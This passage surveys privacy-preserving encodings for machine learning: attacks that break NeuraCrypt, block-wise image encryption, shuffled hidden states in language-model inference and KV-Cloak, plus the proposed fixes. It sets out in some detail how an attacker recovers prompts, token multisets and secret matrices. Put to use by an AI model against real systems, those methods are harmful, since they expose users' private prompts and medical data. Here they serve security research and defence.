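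None of these results reconstructs an X-ray. The attacker already has the originals, and learns which encoding belongs to each and approximately what the secret encoder is. Matching X-rays to encodings can still do harm, since someone with a patient's X-ray could find its encoding and read the diagnosis published with it. Approximating the encoder would help an attacker target any further images the hospital encodes with the same network. Carlini and colleagues calculate that about 60 pairs contain enough numbers to determine the encoder's 30 million weights, but they didn't test the attack with so few.

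In a reply printed in the same paper, NeuraCrypt's designers say that an attacker who already has every original has no reason to attack, and they blame the break on the function they used between layers. They point to their second challenge, which remained unsolved and requires the attacker to recover the encoder from only the encodings and similar public X-rays.

Carlini and colleagues answer that cryptographers expect a scheme to resist attackers who know some originals, which a patient could get by asking the hospital for a copy of their X-ray. They also claim that a scheme could pass the second challenge while publishing images that anyone could reconstruct, which the designers dispute. Carlini and colleagues concede that they have no attack that works from encodings alone and that, for now, a hospital can safely use NeuraCrypt if nobody gets any of its originals. But a hospital cannot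 withdraw published encodings, so it would have to be sure that they would stay safe for decades.

### Why useful encodings can be told apart

In their InstaHide paper, Carlini and colleagues also give a general argument about *instance encoding*, their term for transforming each record before ordinary training. If a model can learn from encodings whether a heart is enlarged, encodings of enlarged and normal hearts must differ in a way a program can detect. An attacker can train similar models for other properties and combine their answers.

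Suppose classifiers trained on the same encodings can learn 200 unrelated yes-or-no properties, each true of half of all images, with an average error rate of 10 per cent. The attacker has one encoding and two images that might have produced it. It runs all 200 classifiers on the encoding and chooses the first image if fewer than 40 per cent of the answers disagree with that image's true properties. If the encoding came from the first image, disagreement averages 10 per cent, so it can reach 40 per cent at most a quarter of the time. If it came from the second, about half the answers disagree by chance, and the share falls below 40 per cent in fewer than 1 in 100 cases. The attacker is therefore right at least 87 per cent of the time.

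In general, if ε is the classifiers' average error and γ is the threshold, the chance of choosing the first image is higher when it is the right one by at least

0.99 − ε/γ

The theorem assumes that the owner encodes images separately from their labels and that the encodings support many unrelated tasks. It also assumes that the classifiers work on encodings and that the attacker can encode its own images to train them. Anyone can encode images with InstaHide, because it has no lasting secret key. With a secret encoder such as NeuraCrypt, the attacker would need the owner to encode images the attacker chooses.

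An encoding for a single task can avoid this result. In the extreme case, replacing each image with its label hides everything else, but whoever can do that already has a perfect classifier. A second theorem generalises this by showing that if encodings for one task are useful and hard to tell apart, anyone with access to the encoder can extract an almost perfect classifier from it. So no one can yet build such an encoder for a diagnosis that even the best models often get wrong.

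The proven limits on privacy are less restrictive for schemes that transform a whole dataset together. For these schemes, Carlini and colleagues prove only that an attacker can detect the replacement of one record with an advantage over guessing of about 1/(3n), where n is the number of records. For 10,000 records, that advantage is about 0.00003, which would be of little concern to a patient.

The theorems also do not show that an attacker can rebuild an image. The answers to 200 yes-or-no questions can distinguish almost any two X-rays but contain far too little information to reconstruct either. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs do not rule out protection against reconstruction. Hwang and colleagues treat such protection as the realistic aim, but their bounds assume that the attacker knows the encoder, so they do not count any protection from a secret key. The bound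 for NeuraCrypt would probably be zero, because its encoder adds no noise and expands every patch.

Carlini and colleagues' paper on NeuraCrypt also proves a theorem about the ideal encoder, which turns an X-ray into a random one with the same diagnosis. Someone with one healthy and one diseased X-ray could encode each repeatedly with fresh keys to get as many labelled training examples as they liked. To diagnose a new X-ray, they would encode it many times, classify the results and take a majority vote. The ideal encoder must therefore already contain the diagnostic rule that the hospital wants others to discover. NeuraCrypt's designers object that nobody has proved neural networks in general cannot serve as private encoders. Carlini and colleagues reply that this theorem is the proof, but it covers only encoders with the properties of the ideal one. A weaker encoder that leaks a little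 more than the diagnosis could still exist.

### Successors to NeuraCrypt

Some of NeuraCrypt's designers later measured the kind of matching that had defeated it. *Syfer* (Yala, Quach and colleagues, 2022) combines trained layers with secret random ones and counts how many guesses an attacker needs to re-identify one image. X-ray classifiers had an average area under the ROC curve of 0.78 with Syfer, compared with 0.86 on the original images and 0.53 with a differentially private method. Classifiers had performed as well with NeuraCrypt as on the original images, so better resistance to matching seems to make classification worse. Yala and colleagues estimate the number of guesses by training an attacker, and a better attacker might need fewer. *PEOPL* (Esfahanizadeh, Yala and colleagues, 2023) continues with random networks and proposes information-theoretic scores for what an average attacker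 or model developer can achieve.

Xiao, Suh and Devadas (2024) have tried to prove protection against reconstruction. In *Formal Privacy Proof of Data Encoding*, they ask whether any encoding can support training while hiding both the data and the encoding function. They report a better balance between usefulness and privacy than earlier proof methods gave. According to *Decoy*, their encodings combine masking with noise.

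*Decoy* proposes a design without noise, for a company that wants to hide the values to be predicted in a time series. The owner reshapes the values into a round Gaussian cloud, applies a secret rotation and scales every record to the same length. The round shape hides the rotation, including from independent component analysis. For an exactly Gaussian cloud, the paper proves a minimum reconstruction error that holds even if the attacker knows the distribution of the original values. In tests on four datasets, no attack that used only the range of the values did better than guessing the midpoint of that range. Like NeuraCrypt, the design assumes that the attacker has no original values to compare with the encodings.

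### A separate key for every image

An owner can limit the damage from leaked originals by using each key only once, so that a leaked image reveals at most its own key. *Disposable-key-based image encryption for collaborative learning of Vision Transformer* (Aso, Shiota and Kiya, 2024) does this with block-wise encryption, which cuts an image into square blocks, shuffles the blocks, and shuffles the pixel values inside them. Each client encrypts its images, sends them to a server for training and can then throw the keys away.

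Aso and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 photographs to 224 by 224 pixels and cut each into 196 blocks of 768 values. The full scheme lowered accuracy a good deal, so they also tested keys that leave some blocks and values in place:

| What each image's key shuffles | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 97.0% |
| All the blocks, but not the values inside them | 91.4% |
| A quarter of the blocks and a quarter of the values | 90.7% |
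| Half of the blocks and half of the values | 89.7% |
| The values inside every block, but not the blocks | 82.5% |
| All the blocks and all the values | 82.7% |

The paper does not test the scheme against any attacks. Its security argument assumes an attacker who has encrypted images and knows the method but has no keys or originals. It cites earlier studies of such attacks on block-wise encryption and argues that separate keys should make the attacks harder. The same literature reports that two early forms of learnable image encryption failed against such attackers.

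The more accurate settings leave a lot of information for an attacker to use. If the key shuffles only the blocks, every block remains readable and only the order of the blocks is hidden. If it shuffles only the values inside blocks, the average of each block is unchanged, so anyone can compute a greyscale thumbnail of 14 by 14 pixels, which is fairly detailed for a photograph that was originally 32 by 32.

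Even the full scheme would fail NeuraCrypt's first challenge. Shuffling moves an image's values without changing them, so someone with an original can sort its values and those of each encrypted image, then look for an exact match without needing a key. Repeated encryptions of one image would match each other in the same way. Clients would have to send 20 such encryptions of every image to reproduce the experiments, which used new keys for every image in each of 20 passes through the data. Aso and colleagues, however, describe a single upload.

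*Beyond Classification* (2026) distinguishes these keyed block operations from blurring. Blurring removes information that even someone who knows exactly how much blur the owner applied can't recover, whereas the block operations keep all the information and rely on the key to hide it.

Recent designs still use this approach. *AI-Driven Secure Data Sharing* (2025) applies learnable encryption to medical images, and *Privacy-Preserving Object Detection for Vision Transformer-Based Models* (2026) multiplies every patch of an image by the same secret matrix. The second design loses much of the benefit of a separate key, because each patch of a leaked image forms a known pair with its encrypted version. A colour patch of 16 by 16 pixels has 768 values, and an image of 640 by 640 pixels contains 1,600 such patches. If the patches vary enough, one leaked image could be enough to calculate the matrix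 and decrypt every other image encrypted with it.

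## Permuted hidden states in language-model inference

When a company runs a language model for its customers, they share a finished model instead of training one together, and the representations can be far larger than the text they encode. The model splits a prompt into tokens and turns each token into a list of numbers, its *hidden state*, which every layer then updates. In Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model, each token becomes 4,096 numbers. Because they can't rely on a reduction in size to protect the text, several privacy schemes permute (shuffle) the hidden states. Hospitals also shuffle patients' rows in some versions of data collaboration, and NeuraCrypt shuffles image patches, but researchers have tested permutation most rigorously on language models.

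### Why the schemes shuffle

Cryptography can already hide a customer's prompt from the company and the company's weights from the customer. In secret sharing, for example, two parties each hold a random-looking part of every number, so 7 might be split into 52 and −45. They can add such numbers easily, but the nonlinear steps of a language model require a lot of communication. In *CENTAUR*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran BERT, a small language model, with an existing system of this kind. One run took 881 seconds, including 865 seconds to send 66 gigabytes of data.

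Shuffling lets one party carry out the nonlinear steps on ordinary numbers. Suppose a step replaces negative numbers with zero, and the hidden state is (3, −1, 2). The parties jointly shuffle it into (2, 3, −1) and reveal it to one of them, who sees all the numbers but not their original positions, and computes (2, 3, 0). Undoing the shuffle gives (3, 0, 2), the correct result.

Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2024) used this method in *PermLLM* to run a six-billion-parameter model at about 3 seconds per token. They report that earlier cryptographic systems took several minutes or more.

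Hidden states can be arranged in a table with one row per token and one column per coordinate. A scheme can then shuffle the rows, the numbers within each row, or both. For steps that combine all the numbers in a row, such as layer normalisation, PermLLM shuffles each row's numbers separately and then shuffles the rows. For steps that process each number independently, it can shuffle the numbers across the whole table.

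### Security by number of orderings

A table with n rows and d columns has n!(d!)ⁿ possible orderings under PermLLM's two-way shuffle. Every table that PermLLM reveals has at least 32 rows, which allows more than 32! orderings, or over 2¹¹⁷. For a list of 4,096 numbers, the count exceeds 2^43,250. Zheng and colleagues conclude that nobody could guess the right ordering. They concede that someone with enormous computing power could instead try every possible prompt until one produced the same set of numbers, but say PermLLM avoids this danger because it reveals the shuffled numbers to the user, who wrote the prompt.

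Luo and colleagues propose Centaur, a scheme that combines secret sharing with a shuffle of the hidden states' coordinates and reveals the shuffled states to a cloud platform. The states usually have at least 768 coordinates, and Luo and colleagues argue that no computer could search 768! orderings.

Luo and colleagues also tested three existing attacks on GPT-2 and scored them with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that the original and the reconstruction share in the same order. The attacks averaged between 75 and 91 per cent on unshuffled states and between 0.4 and 6.4 per cent on shuffled states, not much better than on random numbers. In another test, they moved only some of the coordinates. Moving 20 per cent greatly weakened the attack, which recovered the text only when at least 75 per cent stayed in place. A random shuffle of all 768 coordinates leaves only one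 in place on average.

All three attacks treat each coordinate as if it were still in its original position, so their failure is unsurprising. Luo and colleagues also tried two ways of working out the permutation. Both failed, but an attacker can recover the text without knowing the permutation.

### Checking words instead of orderings

Sorting the numbers can identify a shuffled hidden state, just as it can identify a shuffled image. Suppose a model knows only three words, with these hidden states:

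| Word | Hidden state | The same numbers in order of size |
|---|---|---|
| flu | (0.2, 0.9, −0.4) | (−0.4, 0.2, 0.9) |
| asthma | (0.5, −0.1, 0.3) | (−0.1, 0.3, 0.5) |
| cough | (0.7, 0.2, −0.6) | (−0.6, 0.2, 0.7) |

If the server receives (0.9, −0.4, 0.2), it can sort the numbers and identify the word as "flu" without trying the six possible orderings. With 4,096 coordinates, there are far too many orderings to try, but sorting is still quick. The extra coordinates also tend to make matching easier, because two words are even less likely to have the same list of values.

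This requires a list of possible inputs, which nobody has for photographs or medical measurements, but a language model's vocabulary is a complete list of possible tokens. There are too many whole prompts to check, since a vocabulary of 130,000 tokens allows more than 10²⁵⁵ prompts of 50 tokens. But in GPT-style models, a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so anyone with a copy of the model can identify the first token, then the second given the first, and so on. A 50-token prompt takes at most 6.5 million checks.

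The same word has different hidden states in different sentences. Luo and colleagues, who describe this variation as noise, had expected it to protect the text. But an attacker who has already recovered the preceding words can account for the variation by running the model on them.

Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the attack on two public models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, in *Hidden No More*. They give detailed measurements in an earlier version, *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs*. They used 1,000 web texts of up to 50 tokens and took hidden states from six layers of each model. They accepted close matches as well as exact ones because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different hardware.

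| What the scheme shuffles | Prompts recovered without a single error |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.7–100% |
| The order of the tokens | almost 100% |
| The coordinates within each token | above 99% in earlier layers, slightly lower in later ones |
| Both | 97.6–99.9% |

Shuffling the tokens adds little protection because the model's structure reveals their order. Only one row can come from a single token with nothing before it, only one from that token followed by another, and so on. Thomas and colleagues also used a language model to try likely tokens first, which reduced the search to about 100 candidates per token. A 50-token prompt then took around two minutes to recover. An earlier attack with a trained decoder had scored only about 60 per cent on unshuffled states from late layers, on a measure that gives credit for partly correct text.

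### Which schemes the attack breaks

Thomas and colleagues conclude that PermLLM, Centaur and STIP, an older scheme that also shuffles coordinates, are insecure. They shuffled the hidden states of two public models as these schemes do, but did not report attacks on the complete systems.

Their conclusion is least convincing for PermLLM, because the user who receives the shuffled states already knows the prompt, so recovering the prompt from them does no harm. The attack still refutes the general argument that shuffled hidden states are safe to reveal, and it would matter if a variant of PermLLM sent the states to the model provider instead.

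In STIP and Centaur, the server has a shuffled copy of the model's weights but lacks the table that turns tokens into their first vectors. Thomas and colleagues argue that the server can get around this. Many models reuse this table in their output layer, which the server has in shuffled form. If a model does not, the server could collect vectors from repeated requests.

The attack does not directly apply to models such as BERT, in which each token's state also depends on later tokens, so an attacker cannot recover the text one token at a time. Thomas and colleagues have not broken an unrestricted shuffle, which scatters numbers over the whole table. PermLLM uses an unrestricted shuffle for some steps, but the attack needs only one step with a weaker shuffle.

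### The argument from distance correlation

Luo and colleagues also defend Centaur with a theorem about distance correlation, the measure that NoPeek penalises during training. On average over random weights, a vector's distance correlation with a shuffled linear transform of itself is no higher than its distance correlation with a one-dimensional projection of itself. They regard such a projection as safe and infer that a shuffled state leaks less.

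Thomas and colleagues reject both parts of this argument. One number can be enough to identify a token, since there are more six-digit numbers than tokens in a vocabulary of 130,000. They leave testing this in practice to future work. They also prove that one pair of variables can have a lower distance correlation than another and still allow a more accurate reconstruction. Finally, the theorem considers one vector at a time, whereas their attack uses how each token's state depends on the tokens before it.

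An older attack on unshuffled projections relies more on distances. The attacker measures how far one projected record is from each of the others and makes a histogram of these distances. It then searches its own collection of similar records for one with a matching histogram. An unusual record, for instance, has fewer near neighbours than a typical one. Because a projection roughly preserves distances, the attacker finds a record resembling the original without knowing the projection.

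Permuting each record's coordinates differently prevents this attack, because the distances between the permuted records then reveal little about the original distances. Using the same permutation for every record does not prevent it, because a fixed permutation, like a rotation, preserves distances. STIP applies the same permutation to every token in a prompt.

### Adding noise or splitting up the prompt

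Thomas and colleagues tested whether small changes to the hidden states would stop their attack on Gemma-2-2B. They added Gaussian noise to the token vectors, put a random vector in front of the prompt, or stored the model's weights with fewer bits. The table gives the attack's ROUGE-L score at the most vulnerable layer, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction. The last column compares the modified model's score on a general benchmark with the unmodified model's.

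| Change | Not shuffled | Tokens and coordinates shuffled | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| Noise, standard deviation 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 101.4% |
| Noise, standard deviation 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 5.8% |
| Random vector in front | 0.93 | 0.19 | 102.9% |
| 8-bit weights | 0.89 | 0.73 | 97.6% |
| 4-bit weights | 0.88 | 0.71 | 92.2% |

Noise alone is a poor defence. At the higher noise level, it ruined the model's answers, yet the attacker still recovered most of the text. Combined with shuffling, even the lower noise level almost stopped the attack and did not measurably harm the model. The scores slightly above 100 per cent are within the benchmark's normal variation.

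Combining shuffling with noise may be less secure than it looks. The low level of noise had the same effect whether the scheme shuffled tokens, coordinates or both. When the tokens are out of order, one wrong match can cause the attacker to mismatch the remaining rows, so a more careful search might do better. Thomas and colleagues warn that extensions of their attack could succeed. They describe the attack in the conference abstract as effective against various permutation and noise-based defences. The earlier measurements support this for shuffling or noise alone, but not for the two together.

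Their proposed replacement, also described in *Cascade*, distributes the prompt's tokens among several parties. A party that holds the state of the fourth token but not the first three cannot identify the four tokens one by one. It would have to guess them all together, and a vocabulary of 130,000 gives almost 3 × 10²⁰ combinations. They report that Cascade resists their own attack and earlier ones while keeping computation and communication efficient. As with PrivDFS, which distributes image features among servers, the protection depends on the parties not pooling what they receive.

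### Four equal rows

KV-Cloak combines the shuffle with secret matrices, so sorting the numbers no longer reveals anything directly. It protects the *KV cache*, where a model stores a Key vector and a Value vector for each token in every layer to avoid recomputing them for each new word. Companies often move these caches to other storage or share them between machines, where the people who run the equipment could read them.

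KV-Cloak handles the cache in blocks, typically of 16 tokens. If V contains one row for each token, the protected block is

C = SP(VM + A)

The secret matrix M rotates the columns, and A adds a marker to one row. P shuffles the rows, and the marker lets an authorised reader undo the shuffle. The secret matrix S mixes the rows together. Only P is new for each block, and the designers relied on its 16! possible values, about 21 trillion.

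Yi, Cheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Shuffling Fails* that the number of different outputs matters more than the number of shuffles, and that it depends on the input. Four different rows can appear in 24 orders. If all four rows are equal, every shuffle gives the same output. If the rows are equal except for a marker on one of them, there are four possible outputs, one for each position of the marker, and each results from six of the 24 shuffles.

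The secret matrices do not increase this number because they are the same every time. When all the rows of V are equal, PV = V, and the formula becomes

C = SVM + SPA

Only the second term changes from one block to the next, so 16 rows give 16 outputs instead of 21 trillion. An attacker can produce equal rows with a prompt that repeats one token, because in the models tested, the first layer's Value vectors depend only on the token.

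Subtracting one of these outputs from another cancels the repeated row, leaving a difference that depends only on the marker and the secret matrix S, which KV-Cloak reuses for other people's prompts. Yi and colleagues prove that, under conditions KV-Cloak's default settings normally meet, the full set of outputs reveals the reused secrets well enough to undo the protection. The attack relies on the marker, which authorised readers need. Without it, all the outputs would be identical, and the attacker would have no differences to analyse.

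### What the attack on KV-Cloak recovers

Once the attacker has removed the protection from someone else's block, each row should match the Value vector of a token in the public model. This reveals which tokens the block contains and how often each appears, but not their order. Yi and colleagues call this collection the *token multiset*.

The researchers tested the attack on 3,000 real prompts from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The attack, run on a GPU, recovered every token in every complete block. The tests covered eleven models and thirteen configurations, as the introduction and results state. The abstract gives nine and eleven, but the token counts for the thirteen listed configurations add up to the abstract's own total. The researchers ran only the first layer of the largest model, which has 32 billion parameters. The attack also recovered every token from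 a subset of 602 prompts when the caches came from a working inference server.

The order of the tokens was much harder to recover. Yi and colleagues used a language model to arrange the tokens within each block. It put 28.6 per cent of them in the right position, compared with 7.7 per cent for random ordering, and got only one of the 602 prompts completely right. The arranged texts still had an average similarity in meaning of 0.947 to the originals, where 1 is identical. Random ordering reached 0.817, so wrong order lowers this score only modestly.

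An attacker can learn sensitive information without knowing the order of the tokens. In a test on 100 invented requests, each containing a sensitive item such as a password, card number or name, the attacker knew the surrounding text and had 100 candidates for the missing item. The recovered tokens identified the right candidate in 95 cases and left two candidates tied in the other five. Finding a password without a list of candidates would be harder.

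The attacker must know the public model, submit prompts, and read the protected caches of both its own prompts and the target's. KV-Cloak must also have protected both sets of caches with the same secrets. An employee who can read a company's cache storage might meet all these conditions, but Yi and colleagues did not measure how often real services reuse secrets between customers.

Changing the secrets occasionally helps only until the attacker can probe the system again. When Yi and colleagues replaced both secret matrices and the marker, recovery with the old estimates fell from 100 to 0.4 per cent. Replacing only the row-mixing matrix and the marker reduced it to 1.7 per cent. But when the attacker repeated the whole procedure after all the secrets had changed, recovery returned to 100 per cent. Using separate secrets for each customer or request would be safer.

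Yi and colleagues found that repeated tokens similarly affect PermLLM's two-way shuffle and a token shuffle in Thomas and colleagues' code. With 16 rows, each shuffle had only 16 distinguishable row arrangements. Yi and colleagues did not develop this finding into a full attack on either scheme.

### Encrypting the stored states

KV-Cloak's developers invited a detailed report, received it on 3 November 2026 and confirmed the vulnerability two weeks later. Yi and colleagues propose replacing KV-Cloak with VeilKV, which uses standard authenticated encryption. The encryption hides the stored bytes, and a tag calculated with a secret key shows whether anyone has altered them. VeilKV also ties each private cache to its owner and request, but customers can still share the cache for a public opening that their requests have in common.

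In their tests, VeilKV restored every cache exactly and rejected all 493,640 altered or misdirected ones. It was slower than KV-Cloak, mainly because it encrypts on the CPU and moves data to and from the GPU. For an eight-billion-parameter model, protecting a cache took a median of 103 to 555 milliseconds, depending on the prompt's length, compared with 32 to 33 for KV-Cloak. Restoring it took 37 to 494 milliseconds, compared with 50 to 52.

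VeilKV protects caches only in storage. A trusted part of the system has to decrypt them before the model can use them, so a customer who does not trust the company running the model needs a different defence.

### Changing the model as well as the prompt

Lin, Zhang and colleagues at ByteDance and Nanjing University proposed covariant obfuscation in March 2026, in *Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation (Technical Report)*. The method is meant to hide the prompt from the company that runs the model. The client transforms both the data and the weights so that the two changes cancel out. For example, if a model multiplies its input by 4 and the private input is 3, the client could send an input of 15 and a model that multiplies by 0.8, and the server would still get 12. The method also disguises the output, which the client converts back.

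Formally, if x is the input, θ the weights and f the original model, the disguised model f̃ should satisfy

f̃(φ_X(x), φ_Θ(θ)) ≈ φ_Y(f(x, θ))

where the three functions φ disguise the input, the weights and the output. The server's result is then approximately a disguised version of the right answer.

In AloePri, the client secretly permutes the vocabulary and changes the model to match. "Diabetes" might become "umbrella", and the changed model would treat "umbrella" as "diabetes". A server that looks up the tokens in the public model would get nonsense.

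The server could still compare the changed weights with the public originals. In the multiplication example, anyone who knows that the original weight was 4 can divide it by the changed weight, 0.8, to find that the client multiplied the input by 5. AloePri therefore adds noise to the weights and transforms them with further secret matrices to hide the vocabulary's permutation.

AloePri reduced the accuracy of DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, a model with 671 billion parameters, by at most 3.5 per cent, and the protected model ran about as fast as the unprotected one. Several existing attacks against AloePri recovered fewer than 5 per cent of the tokens. Lin and colleagues report that some older methods reduced accuracy by more than 30 per cent and still let attackers recover over half the tokens.

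These results are much better, but like Centaur's, they cover only the attacks tried. A fixed permutation of the vocabulary is a substitution cipher, so the most common token in the original text maps to the most common token in the disguised text. Lin and colleagues consider an attacker who records token frequencies over time. A client could limit this by changing the permutation often, but would have to transform and upload the model again each time. Clients with different secrets also need separate copies of the model on the server, which is expensive for a model this large.

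*Ask in the Crowd* (November 2026) describes a defence that shuffles whole prompts. The client writes several decoy endings for the same opening, adds noise to the real and decoy endings, and sends them all in random order. The server can process the shared opening once, but it has to run the model on every ending.
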